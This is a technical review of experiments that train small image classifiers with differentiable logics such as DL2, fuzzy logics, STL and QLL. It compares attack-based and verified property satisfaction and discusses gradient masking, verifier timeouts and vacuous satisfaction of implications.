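Opposite faces of a die can never be visible together. *Not-Both* forbids the network from predicting two opposite faces. *Exactly-One* also requires it to predict one face from each opposite pair. The radius was 4/255 for both.

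| Logic | Accuracy | Not-Both proved | Unknown | Accuracy | Exactly-One proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 5.6 | 83.8 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 |
| DL2 | 83.7 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 4.4 | 83.7 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Gödel | 83.8 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 5.6 | 83.4 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 83.8 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 5.6 | 84.4 | 5.9 ± 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Product | 83.6 | 12.9 ± 13.2 | 4.4 | 84.2 | 3.4 ± 3.4 | 10.3 |
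| Yager, r = 2 | 82.9 | 11.8 ± 11.3 | 6.2 | 85.9 | 3.4 ± 3.1 | 6.4 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 83.8 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 0.9 | 82.9 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 4.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 82.9 | 69.7 ± 17.4 | 2.4 | 82.5 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 |

On Not-Both, STL and QLL perform about equally well and far better than everything else. At their best settings, QLL (p = 2) reached 82.9% and STL (ν = 1) reached 82.4%, a difference of two regions out of 340 over all five runs. STL leads when p and ν are both 1 or both 5, and QLL leads when they are both 2 or both 10. Over the four settings, their averages are within half a percentage point of each other.

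The Gödel and Łukasiewicz results for Not-Both exactly match the baseline's in accuracy, proved regions and unknown regions, including at half the radius. STL and QLL also produced matching results from matching losses, so the most likely explanation is that the logic loss never changed a weight and these networks are identical to the baseline. The random-sample scores differ by 0.3 points, but using different random samples could explain that.

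It is less clear why the losses would have had no effect. The paper defines Gödel's "not" as a step, equal to 1 when its input is exactly 0 and to 0 otherwise, so it has no slope for training to use. That could explain the Gödel result, but the paper gives product logic the same "not", and the product networks differ slightly from the baseline. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz rows for Not-Both probably reflect a failed training signal rather than how well those logics work.

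No logic does well on Exactly-One. QLL has the highest average, at 14.7%, but its lead over STL is smaller than either logic's standard deviation, and STL would be slightly ahead if all its unknown regions satisfied the property. DL2 and all four fuzzy logics score below the baseline. Even at half the radius, QLL reaches only 42.4%, compared with 34.7% for STL and 27.6% for the baseline. Exactly-One is harder than Not-Both because a network can satisfy Not-Both by predicting few faces, whereas predicting too few also violates Exactly-One.

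The fuzzy results for Exactly-One also look irregular, probably because some verification runs are missing from the averages. An average over five runs of 68 test images must be a multiple of 1/340, or about 0.29%. Each of the four fuzzy logics has at least one verified or unknown share, at the full or half radius, that is not a multiple of 1/340. All of these shares would fit an average over three or four runs.

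### Why QLL might win

Flinkow and colleagues suggest several reasons for the ranking. QLL's losses have the same unbounded range as cross-entropy, its gradients persist after the property holds, its "and" and "or" converge to the true maximum and minimum, and it is shadow-lifting. The results distinguish between these reasons more clearly than the paper's discussion suggests.

Strong classification robustness isolates the effect of DL2's cut-off at zero. Without the cut-off, verified satisfaction rose from 24.2% to 93.4% on digits and from 15.2% to 99.0% on clothing. With the cut-off, DL2 reached 95.6% and 85.0% at half the radius, as one would expect if training stopped as soon as the attack point crossed the threshold and left only a thin margin. Because the loss without the cut-off always rewards a higher logit, some of the gain may come simply from raising every logit, as explained earlier.

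Removing the cut-off both lets the loss go below zero and keeps its gradient from vanishing. For classification robustness, QLL's loss is never negative, like DL2's, but its gradient never vanishes. QLL still did far better than DL2 on this property, which suggests that the gradient matters more than the loss's range.

An earlier version of the team's logic suggests the same. In *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, Flinkow and Monahan (2026) replaced DL2's max(a − b, 0) with softplus, log(1 + e^(a−b)), a rounded version of the same curve that is always positive and never quite flat. On the dice images, with a radius of 4/255, Marabou proved the opposite-faces property for every image with the new logic and for 51.5% with DL2. The new logic also had smoother versions of "and" and "or", and its accuracy was lower (78.9% against 82.6%), so softplus alone may not explain the difference.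 But the result shows that a logic doesn't need an unbounded range to do well.

Larger values of p and ν bring QLL and STL closer to the exact minimum and maximum, but they did not lead to more proofs. On the clothing property, QLL did best at p = 1, its softest setting, and about ten points worse at 5 and 10. STL was slightly better at ν = 1 than at 10. On Not-Both, both logics did best at 1 or 2. Results varied enough between seeds that the downward trend may not be real, but there is no sign of an upward one. Training with Gödel logic, which uses the exact minimum and maximum, produced no proofs of classification robustness.

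Varnai and Dimarogonas hypothesized that shadow-lifting helps. Flinkow and colleagues state that their experiments confirm this, because the fuzzy logics did worse than the logics with shadow-lifting.

The fuzzy logics differ from the others in several ways, though, including their range and comparison rule. A fairer test is to compare product logic, the only fuzzy logic here that is shadow-lifting, with the other three fuzzy logics, and there shadow-lifting made no visible difference. None of the four had any proofs of classification robustness. Product logic reached 12.9% on Not-Both, where the others had 11.8% to 12.4%, and 3.4% on Exactly-One, where they had 2.9% to 5.9%.

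QLL's settings support the same conclusion. At p = 10, nearly all the gradient goes to the worst comparison unless another is almost as bad, so QLL has little shadow-lifting. It still reached 88.0% on the clothing property at that setting, while DL2, which is fully shadow-lifting, reached 31.0%.

The 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues had already found little benefit from shadow-lifting under attack. One of its properties sorted German traffic signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and required the network to give each group a combined probability of at most 2% or at least 98%. Under attack, the baseline satisfied this for 63.6% of the test images, Łukasiewicz logic for 94.2%, Gödel for 93.6%, Yager for 93.1%, product for 92.8% and DL2 for 88.6%. Product and DL2, the two shadow-lifting logics, scored lowest of the five. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that strong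 derivatives matter more than shadow-lifting. These are attack scores from single runs, and each attack used its own logic's loss, so the order among the top four means little. Even so, the 2024 conclusion fits the 2026 data better than the 2026 paper's own conclusion.

None of this explains why STL falls so far behind QLL on the clothing property. Like QLL, STL is shadow-lifting and has a persistent gradient and an unbounded range. Flinkow and colleagues point out that STL's gradient differs more from that of the true maximum than QLL's does. But the difference should shrink as ν grows, and STL's results stay between 25% and 29% at every setting. With both parameters at 10, the two losses should be close. STL and QLL do get almost equal results on Not-Both (71.5% and 72.1%), but on the clothing property they get 26.6% and 88.0%, so something other than the limiting shape of "and" must cause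 the gap. The attack is one candidate, because each logic supplies the loss that the attack is designed to raise during training.

### How far to trust the ranking

The experiments used the same settings for every logic, with no individual tuning, which may suit some logics better than others. A different loss balance, or training on a stricter property to build in a margin, might close part of the gap for DL2, but the experiments tried neither. STL and QLL each had four settings on two of the properties, and so four chances at a high score. This matters on Not-Both, where the scores are close, but not on the clothing property, where QLL's worst setting would still win easily.

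The verified samples are small. The averages cover 100 images for each of the two larger data sets and all 68 test images for the dice. The images are the same for every logic, so an unusually easy sample would raise all the scores together, but it could still distort the gaps between them. The networks are also tiny, and the researchers call the experiments "purely demonstrative".

Another reason for caution is that the team that designed QLL also ran the test. Its earlier results on the dice give some idea of how much the figures change with the set-up. The rows below all concern the rule against predicting opposite faces, and the last column is the team's own logic, which changed between rounds.

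| Round | Radius | Baseline | DL2 | STL | Team's logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16/255 | 0 | 0 | not tested | 100 |
| January 2026 | 4/255 | 25.9 | 83.8 | 98.5 | 100 |
| January 2026 | 16/255 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 92.7 |
| March 2026 | 4/255 | 20.6 | 51.5 | not tested | 100 |
| March 2026 | 16/255 | 0 | 1.5 | not tested | 91.2 |
| May 2026, best setting | 4/255 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 82.4 | 82.9 |

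The 2025 row comes from a poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025), *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*. It excludes timeouts from the denominator. Marabou timed out on 20 of the 69 images for DL2 and on three for the team's logic. The January figures come from the slides of a talk by Flinkow (2026), *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks*, and the March figures come from Flinkow and Monahan.

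The team's logic always comes first and the baseline never beats DL2, but the percentages vary widely. DL2's result at 4/255 fell from 83.8% to 51.5% to 13.5% over four months. A different training radius could explain much of this drop. The May networks were trained at 4/255, while the 2025 networks were trained at 16/255. If the January and March networks were also trained at 16/255, then 4/255 was only a quarter of their training radius. Accuracy also changed, with the team's logic 8.3 points less accurate than the baseline in January and QLL at its best setting 0.3 points more accurate in May.

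The January results also suggest that the tie between STL and QLL on Not-Both may depend on the radius. STL nearly matched the team's logic at 4/255 but had hardly any proofs at 16/255, where verification timed out on 11 of its images. The May experiments did not test radii above 4/255.

There appears to be no independent replication yet. The theoretical paper by Capucci and colleagues shares two authors with the May study. They leave all the experiments to that study and thank Flinkow for running the first machine learning experiments with QLL. They also cite it as showing that a lower loss doesn't lead to good verification results with any of the popular logics, which overlooks STL's 99.0% on strong classification robustness and 82.4% on Not-Both.

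Other groups have compared logics on measures other than verification success. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic on a task in which a network must add handwritten digits. Product logic did well despite the usual worry that its gradients vanish, and the paper attributes this to short rules and plentiful supervision. The comparison did not use a verifier, so it neither supports nor contradicts the May ranking.

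Replicating the experiment would take modest resources. Flinkow and colleagues have published their code, and the whole experiment took about twelve and a half days on one machine with a single consumer graphics card. Most of that time went on verification, so adding seeds for DL2, STL and QLL on classification robustness alone would take much less time.

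## Why networks that survive attacks fail verification

In these experiments, most networks that survive attacks fail verification because they have counterexamples the attack missed. In the 2024 digit experiment, Flinkow and colleagues attacked the DL2 network and found no counterexample to its property around any test image, but Marabou found counterexamples in 283 of the 500 regions it checked. Timeouts usually explain less of the gap between attack-based and verified satisfaction, but they may explain most of it for some networks trained with QLL.

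### Splitting the gap

Let S be the share of test regions that survive an attack, P the share that the verifier proves, and T the share where the property really holds. Then

$$S - P = (S - T) + (T - P).$$

The first bracket is the share of regions with a counterexample that the attack missed. The second is the share where the property holds but the verifier did not prove it. Nobody knows T exactly, but it has two upper limits. It is at most P + U, where U is the share of unknown verdicts, because the verifier found a counterexample in all the remaining regions. It also cannot exceed the share of regions that survive any other attack. These limits give a minimum for the first bracket and a maximum for the second.

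For the 2024 DL2 network at the training radius, all regions survived the attack, but verification proved the property in only 14.6% of them and timed out in 28.8%. The property therefore holds in at most 43.4% of the regions, which means the attack missed counterexamples in at least 56.6%. Timeouts account for at most 28.8 points of the 85.4-point gap between surviving the attack and being verified. For the fuzzy logic network, the attack missed counterexamples in at least 53.2% of the regions, and timeouts account for at most 41.4 points of the gap. On the baseline, Marabou refuted the property in all 500 regions, although 79.68% of the test regions had survived the attack. The attack missed these counterexamples even though it ran for twice as many steps in testing as in training.

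The 2026 experiments allow a finer split because Flinkow and colleagues attacked each logic-trained network twice, once trying to raise the loss of the logic used in training (the own-loss attack) and once trying to raise QLL's loss. The table gives percentages of test regions, with STL at ν = 5 and QLL at p = 5. The last two columns apply the limits above to the gap between the own-loss attack and verification results.

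| Property | Logic | Survive own loss | Survive QLL loss | Proved | Unknown | Missed by own loss, at least | True but unproved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, digits | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 94.4 | 0.3 |
| | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 47.3 | 12.7 |
| | STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 64.5 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
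| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 38.0 | 30.8 |
| | STL | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 | 43.6 | 30.4 |
| | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Not-Both, dice | DL2 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 78.0 | 4.4 |
| | STL | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | 0.9 | 22.7 | 0.9 |
| | QLL | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 2.4 | 23.5 | 2.4 |

The attacks on digits and clothing covered the full test set, but verification covered only about 100 images. A verified rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about five points, and averaging over seeds does not reduce it because every seed used the same images. This problem does not affect the drop from one attack to the other or the dice figures, for which verification covered all 68 test photographs.

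### Two attacks on the same networks

The own-loss attack on the Gödel networks was hardly better than random noise. Of the digit regions, 94.7% survived it, while 95.3% of randomly chosen points satisfied the property. Only 0.3% of the regions survived the attack with QLL's loss. For the other three fuzzy logics, 92% to 94% survived the own-loss attack and 0.2% to 0.3% survived the QLL attack.

Comparing these scores with the baseline's is misleading. The baseline has no logic of its own, so the researchers attacked it only with QLL's loss, and 0% of its regions survived. Gödel logic's 94.7% comes from a different attack. Under the attack used on the baseline, its improvement is only 0.3 points.

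Strong classification robustness provides the cleanest comparison of the two attacks on DL2 networks, because the DL2 and QLL losses for this property differ only in DL2's cut-off at zero. On the same networks, the attack found no counterexamples on either data set with DL2's loss, but with QLL's loss it found them in 37.3% of the digit regions and 60.6% of the clothing regions. The cut-off must therefore have hidden these counterexamples.

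Flinkow and colleagues conclude that the gap between attack-based and verified satisfaction is consistently smaller with QLL. Under own-loss attacks, the gap is smaller than with DL2 and the fuzzy logics, but not always smaller than with STL. On the dice property Exactly-One, for example, it is 31.2 points for STL and 36.8 for QLL. A small gap can also result from poor performance on both tests. Under the QLL attack, the gap for classification robustness on digits is 0.3 points for Gödel logic and 21.8 for QLL, because the Gödel networks fail almost everywhere in both tests.

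The QLL attack is a biased test because only the QLL networks had trained against it. It is also sometimes the weaker attack. On Exactly-One, 44.7% of the STL networks' regions survived QLL's attack, while 41.8% survived STL's own. A fairer score would count a region as surviving only if both attacks failed there.

Even the QLL attack misses many counterexamples on the dice photographs. For Not-Both, it found no counterexample in 56.5% of the baseline's regions, but Marabou's verdicts show that the property holds in at most 18.0%. For the QLL networks, the figures are 95.3% and at most 72.1%. A violation of Not-Both requires high scores for two opposite faces at the same point. The loss steers the attack mainly towards the pair that is closest to a violation at the start, but a violation might have been easier to reach with another pair. The attack and the verifier may also have used slightly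 different regions, for example if only one of them kept pixels within their valid range.

### How a flat loss hides counterexamples

Gradient masking occurs when a network has counterexamples but the gradient does not lead an attack to them. Suppose the input is a single number x between −0.5 and 0.5, the true class's logit is y = 1 − 2x, and the property is y ≥ 0.5. The property holds up to x = 0.25 and fails beyond it. At x = 0, the DL2 loss is max(0.5 − 1, 0) = 0 and its slope is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. The QLL loss is 0.5 − y = 2x − 0.5, which has a slope of 2 everywhere, so the same attack moves right until it reaches x = 0.5, where y = 0 and the property fails.

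Restarting from random points would soon find a violation in this small example, since a quarter of the interval violates the property. In a box with 784 dimensions, the violations may occupy such a tiny fraction of the volume that a random start will rarely land on one. The attack then amounts to random sampling, which fits the Gödel results.

A flat loss hinders the attack less when violations are common. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues also trained digit networks for standard robustness. For the baseline, 79.41% of random points satisfied the property but only 0.02% of regions survived the attack, probably because some restarts landed on violations, where the attack could follow the slope. For the networks trained with DL2 and fuzzy logic, over 99% of random points satisfied the property, and 80.82% and 93.47% of regions survived, respectively. Training that removes only the common violations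 can therefore disable the attack while the rare ones remain. No verifier or second attack has checked either survival score, so both may be too high.

The same flatness weakens training because only the prediction loss updates the network when the property holds at the attack point. This is probably why the fuzzy networks perform so much like the baseline on classification robustness, with almost no regions surviving the QLL attack and none verified. Someone monitoring the logic loss during training would see a low value and might mistake it for success.

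STL's shortfall is harder to explain because its loss should not be flat. Even so, its attack found no violation in 99.8% of the clothing regions, compared with 56.2% for QLL's attack. STL training seems to work better on properties where STL's attack is stronger. On both dice properties, the attack was about as strong as QLL's, and the two logics led to similar numbers of proofs. On classification robustness and the clothing property, it was much weaker, and STL led to far fewer proofs. This suggests that the shortfall comes largely from the points STL's attack supplies during training, although a handful of properties is not much evidence.

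The attack may be weak for two reasons. First, part of STL's gradient points the wrong way, as explained earlier, so an attack can raise the loss by widening a margin that is already large. The second reason would apply only to the clothing property, which has one half for garments and one for shoes, with only one half relevant to each image. If the code gives the other half a score of exactly 0, STL's "and" returns 0 whenever the relevant half holds, which makes the loss as flat as DL2's. That would explain why DL2 and STL have such similar results on this property, but nobody has tested either explanation.

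### The attack DL2 was designed for

DL2's attack can still have a gradient to follow where DL2's loss is flat, because the original attack by Fischer and colleagues lowers the loss of the negated property. In the example above, the negated loss is essentially max(y − 0.5, 0), which equals 0.5 at x = 0 and falls as x increases, so the attack moves directly toward the violation.

In this version, the negated loss becomes flat as soon as the attack crosses x = 0.25, so the attack may return a point that only just violates the property. The DL2 loss that training then tries to reduce is small at such a point. QLL's loss slopes on both sides of the boundary, so the attack can find a violation and then make it worse.

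The attacks in the 2024 and 2026 comparisons and in the 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues raise the property's own loss. DL2's poor results therefore partly reflect the choice of attack. Training every logic against the same attack, such as one that raises QLL's loss, would show how much of the difference in results remains when only the loss used to update the weights varies.

### Why a low loss at an attack point guarantees nothing

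Let M be the largest value of the logic loss anywhere in a region, and let a be the point that the attack returns. The loss at a can be written as

$$L(a) = M - g, \qquad g \ge 0,$$

where g is the amount by which the attack falls short of the true worst case. Training lowers L(a), which is a lower bound on M. If L(a) falls because M has fallen, the network has improved. If it falls because g has grown, the attack has become worse and the network may be no closer to meeting the property.

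The weight update treats a, the point the attack returns, as fixed, so training does not optimize the network to weaken the attack. But if an update happens to make the attack fail, the loss at a is low, and later updates are not directed at fixing the violation the attack missed. Under DL2, for instance, the loss at a can be 0 while M has any value from 0 upwards.

A proof instead needs an upper bound on M. If that bound is zero or below, the property must hold throughout the region. Training on proved bounds uses this fact. Flinkow and colleagues call the attack loss an upper bound in one passage of the 2024 comparison, but correctly call it a lower bound when they discuss future work.

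The derivation in the DL2 paper shows where the guarantee is lost. Fischer and colleagues start from the aim of minimising the probability that a counterexample exists, then turn this into a game in which an adversary looks for counterexamples and an optimiser adjusts the weights. The two formulations are equivalent if the adversary finds a counterexample whenever there is one. Such an adversary would be a complete verifier, but PGD only approximates one and can miss counterexamples.

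The theory behind QLL does not yet close this gap. Capucci and colleagues' theorem, which gives each loss value a logical meaning, applies only to formulas without quantifiers, so it does not cover properties that must hold for every input in a region. Flinkow and colleagues expect that a bound connecting the loss at test time to verified satisfaction will require a version of QLL with quantifiers. Such a bound would be valuable because calculating a loss takes far less computation than running a verifier.

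### What timeouts leave open

With DL2 on the clothing property, 99.8% of regions survived the own-loss attack, but Marabou proved only 31.0%, a gap of 68.8 points. The QLL attack found counterexamples in 38.2% of regions, which narrows the gap to 30.8 points. Marabou refuted 32.4% of regions and returned "unknown" for 36.6%, so the remaining gap probably consists mostly of undecided regions.

The totals do not prove this, because the attack may have missed counterexamples in some regions that Marabou refuted. On the baseline, Marabou refuted the clothing property in 79.2% of regions and the QLL attack found counterexamples in 64.2%, so the attack missed at least about a fifth of the refuted regions. If it also missed a fifth of them on the DL2 networks, about 6 of the 30.8 points would be missed counterexamples and about 25 would be undecided regions. Results for each region would show the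 actual split.

Some of the undecided regions appear to have counterexamples that a short attack can find. For classification robustness on digits, the QLL attack found counterexamples in 32.2% of the QLL networks' regions, while Marabou refuted only 24.0% and returned "unknown" for 30.0%. If the verified sample is typical, the "unknown" regions with counterexamples make up at least eight percentage points of that 30.0%. Running the attack before the verifier would turn these into refutations and lower the upper bound on verified satisfaction from 76.0% to 67.8%.

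In one case, timeouts clearly account for all the verification failures. For strong classification robustness on digits, the QLL networks survived both attacks in every test region. Marabou proved the property in 93.4% of the sampled regions, refuted it in none and timed out on the other 6.6%. At half the radius, it proved the property in every region.

### Counterexamples that strong attacks miss

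Better attacks can reduce the gap, but even very strong ones can miss most of the counterexamples in a network. *SoundnessBench* trained 26 networks with a planted counterexample in each of 260 regions, then attacked them using PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. These attacks found a counterexample in 54 regions, so attack-based satisfaction was 79%, although the property was false in every region.

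The inputs had only 10 to 75 dimensions, so the networks did not need to be large for the counterexamples to be hard to find. They were hard to find because the property failed only in a small area around each one. In the two networks examined, moving a counterexample by an average of 0.00026 or 0.00073 per coordinate restored the correct prediction, in boxes with half-widths of 0.5 and 0.2. The training method also kept the wrong class's lead small, because larger leads made the counterexamples easier to find.

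Complete verifiers also failed to resolve some of these regions. With a limit of 100 seconds, the 2024 version of Marabou found no counterexamples in five of the eight network designs it supported. It reported no false proofs, so it left those regions undecided. An "unknown" verdict on a region that has survived a strong attack is therefore not good evidence that the property holds. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported false proofs for some networks with average-pooling layers. The researchers traced these errors to a shared software library, whose developers have since fixed it.

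These networks were designed to be difficult, so the 79% is not an estimate for ordinary networks. In the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues reported on, a simple attack-based tool found nearly as many counterexamples as the winning verifier. Networks trained with a logic loss may fall between these two cases, because their training removes easy counterexamples but does not plant hard ones. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes the same uncertainty for robustness in general, which attacks can overestimate and verification can underestimate.

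### From training images to test images

A network might also satisfy a property around its training images but not around new ones. This cannot explain the gaps above, because the researchers measured both attack-based and verified satisfaction on test images. It could explain why a network whose logic loss was low during training does badly on both measures. None of the logic-loss studies described here verifies regions around both training and test images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

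The QLL networks for classification robustness misclassify 3.9% of the digit test images, and the property automatically fails around those images, but they account for only about an eighth of the regions where the QLL attack found counterexamples. For strong classification robustness, all the QLL networks' test regions survived the attack, so any drop in robustness from training to test images must be too small for the attack to detect. The drop could be larger for the dice networks, which had only 272 training photographs.

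Research on certified training, which minimises a proved bound on the loss, suggests that the effect can matter. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added generated images to the training data for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This raised certified accuracy (also called verified accuracy) by up to 5.28 percentage points. The gains were largest for networks whose accuracy had differed most between training and test images, and the added images removed most of that difference. These networks were not trained with logic losses, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

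A direct test would be to verify 100 training images and compare the result with the existing figure for test images. With the limit of 30 seconds per image used in 2026, verification would take at most 50 minutes per network.

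## Accuracy lost and properties satisfied emptily

Training with a logic loss can leave accuracy almost unchanged or nearly destroy it, depending on the property and the logic. The clearest figures come from the training experiments in the 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, who tested the trained networks with attacks but not with a verifier. Each figure comes from a single run. The table gives accuracy on test images in percent.

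| Property | Images | Radius | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | Digits | 0.4 | 99.17 | 92.97 | 91.02 |
| Standard robustness | Clothing | 0.2 | 89.79 | 79.22 | 75.23 |
| Sign groups | Traffic signs | 16/255 | 98.66 | 98.27 | 98.05 to 98.32 |

On digits, the networks trained for standard robustness made about eight times as many errors as the baseline with DL2 and about eleven times as many with fuzzy logic. On clothing, errors at least doubled, but attack-based satisfaction rose from 0.02% to 58.14% with DL2 and 86.89% with fuzzy logic. Flinkow and colleagues describe the general loss as "a slight expense of prediction accuracy", which fits the results on traffic signs but not those on clothing.

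### What decides the cost

How much accuracy drops depends largely on whether the property agrees with the labels. The sign-group property requires each group of traffic signs to have a total probability of at most 2% or at least 98%. A network that gives the correct sign a probability of 98% already satisfies it, because the correct sign's group then has at least 98% and the other groups share at most 2%. Reducing the prediction loss therefore mostly reduces the logic loss too. Standard robustness, by contrast, ignores the labels, and a network can satisfy it by giving the same output for every input, which the prediction loss penalizes.

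A larger radius makes this conflict worse. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 would put a uniform grey image inside every box. The property allowed each probability to move by at most 0.1, so the output for every image would have to stay within 0.1 of the output for grey. At least one of the ten digits has a probability of 0.1 or less on the grey image, so the network could never give that digit more than 0.2, even on a perfect example of it. The digit experiment used a radius of 0.4, which is not far below 0.5.

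The number of outputs that the property restricts probably also affects how much accuracy is lost. Standard robustness limits all ten probabilities. In the verified digit experiment, which restricted only the true class's logit, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.4 points at the same radius. In the 2026 comparison, QLL lost two to three points on the clothing and footwear property. These experiments also differ in their networks and losses, and none varies one factor at a time.

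The weight on the logic loss also affects accuracy. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) trained on the traffic-sign property without any attack points, and accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. They had given the logic loss five to seven times the weight of the prediction loss and deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training images.

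### A network that avoids the word "cat"

The largest losses came from the property that compares cats with dogs and frogs, which has one rule for each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule for cats is

$$f(x)_{\text{cat}} \ge 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)_{\text{dog}} \ge f(x)_{\text{frog}},$$

where the outputs are probabilities and x ranges over a box of radius 24/255. The intended lesson is that a cat looks more like a dog than like a frog. But an "if" statement is also true whenever its premise is false, so a network can satisfy this one by never giving "cat" a probability of 0.1. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

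Fuzzy logics define implication ("if") in several ways. Reichenbach's and Goguen's versions both belong with product logic, and the Kleene–Dienes version is an alternative to Gödel's. Flinkow and colleagues compared them after ten epochs of ordinary training. The last column of the table below is accuracy multiplied by attack-based satisfaction.

| Logic | Accuracy | Random points satisfying | Survive attack | Product |
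|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 | 23 |
| DL2 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 | 40 |
| Gödel | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 | 51 |
| Goguen | 52.50 | 97.65 | 79.65 | 42 |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66 | 99.97 | 97.07 | 18 |
| Yager | 16.59 | 99.47 | 24.60 | 4 |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 16.05 | 99.21 | 9.54 | 2 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 13.93 | 99.38 | 21.79 | 3 |
| Reichenbach | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 | 2 |

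Guessing at random would give 10% accuracy. Networks trained with five of the logics scored not far above that, and Flinkow and colleagues explain that these networks learned to keep the correct class's score low. The Łukasiewicz network has the best score under attack in the table but is nearly useless as a classifier. The Reichenbach network lost even more accuracy and still failed under attack on most images. However, each attack used the loss from the network's own logic, so part of the gap between these two networks could come from a weaker attack on the Łukasiewicz one.

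### Why training makes the premise false

*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) points out that every fuzzy implication decreases as the truth value of its premise rises. Lowering that value therefore never makes the rule less true, and under most logics it makes the rule truer.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a frog scores of 0.8 for frog, 0.05 for cat and 0.05 for dog. The rule for cats already holds, because the cat score is below the threshold of 0.1. But the fuzzy comparison rule gives "0.05 ≥ 0.1" a truth value of 0.67 and "0.05 ≥ 0.8" a truth value of 0.12, so the fuzzy losses are well above zero. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the cat score down and the dog score up at these scores, ignoring the other nine rules. The formulas for Łukasiewicz, Gödel and Goguen apply when a exceeds b; otherwise the rule counts as fully true.

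| Logic | "If A then B" | Slope in a | Push on cat, down | Push on dog, up | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | (not A) or B | 0 here | 0 | 0 | 65.5 |
| Gödel | b | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 58.9 |
| Goguen | b/a | −b/a² | 2.4 | 3.3 | 52.5 |
| Yager | bᵃ | bᵃ log b | 4.6 | 3.0 | 16.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b | −1 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 18.7 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | b − 1 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 13.1 |
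| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | −1 here | 8.9 | 0 | 13.9 |

The networks that collapsed were exactly those trained with logics that push harder on the cat score than on the dog score. The match is close, but one invented photograph cannot prove the cause. Flinkow and colleagues write that Łukasiewicz logic can never lower confidence in the premise, but the slope of −1 in their list of derivatives implies that it does.

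DL2 also rewards a false premise, but only when the rule is broken. Suppose the network gives cat 0.7, frog 0.2 and dog 0.1. The DL2 loss is (0.7 − 0.1) × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.06. Its slope is 0.1 with respect to the gap between cat and dog, and 0.6 with respect to the gap between frog and dog, so training mainly corrects the conclusion.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) argues that lowering the premise is often the best correction. It is right for the frog photograph, since the animal is not a cat. On this reasoning, Flinkow and colleagues considered Reichenbach's version the only one that sensibly both raises conclusions and lowers premises, but the network trained with it was the least accurate of all.

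Most images are irrelevant to most rules, but all images affect the same weights. Nine photographs in ten are not cats, and training on each of them can lower the cat score. He, Dai and Li (2022) call this tendency implication bias in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They trained a small network on coloured shapes with the single rule "if blue, then circle". The network initially recognised blue correctly, but it stopped predicting blue for any shape because most of the shapes were neither blue nor circular.

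In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the comparison has zero gradient once the cat score exceeds 0.1, so it does not directly lower the score of a confidently recognised cat. The collapse probably began with the other images and spread to the cat images through the shared weights. Once a real cat's score had fallen below 0.1, the loss would also have lowered it directly.

These logics do not always cause the collapse. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues trained on nearly the same rules without attack points, and Łukasiewicz logic kept 76.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 79.06% for the baseline. Reichenbach's version lost no accuracy. They had tried 15 weights for each logic loss and kept the one with the highest product of accuracy and satisfaction, which rules out any weight that ruins accuracy. On clothing images, Łukasiewicz logic still lost 13 percentage points.

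### Training methods meant to avoid the shortcut

He and colleagues reduce the influence of irrelevant images by dropping every image whose loss is below a threshold, or by squaring the losses so that small ones produce smaller gradients. In one test, the network learned to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs arranged as sums, with one labelled image per class. Accuracy was 19% with the ordinary Reichenbach loss and 86% with the reweighted one. On a task with 100 classes and weaker rules, the gain was less than one percentage point. The method relies on irrelevant images having small losses. The frog photograph above has a Reichenbach loss of 0.59, so reweighting might not have helped the earlier CIFAR-10 networks.

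The term "shortcut satisfaction" comes from Li, Liu and colleagues' *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), first presented at ICLR in 2023. They removed the labels from every handwritten 6 in the training set and supplied a rule instead: if the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule for 91.3% of the sixes by learning not to classify the rotated images as 9s, but it recognised none of the sixes.

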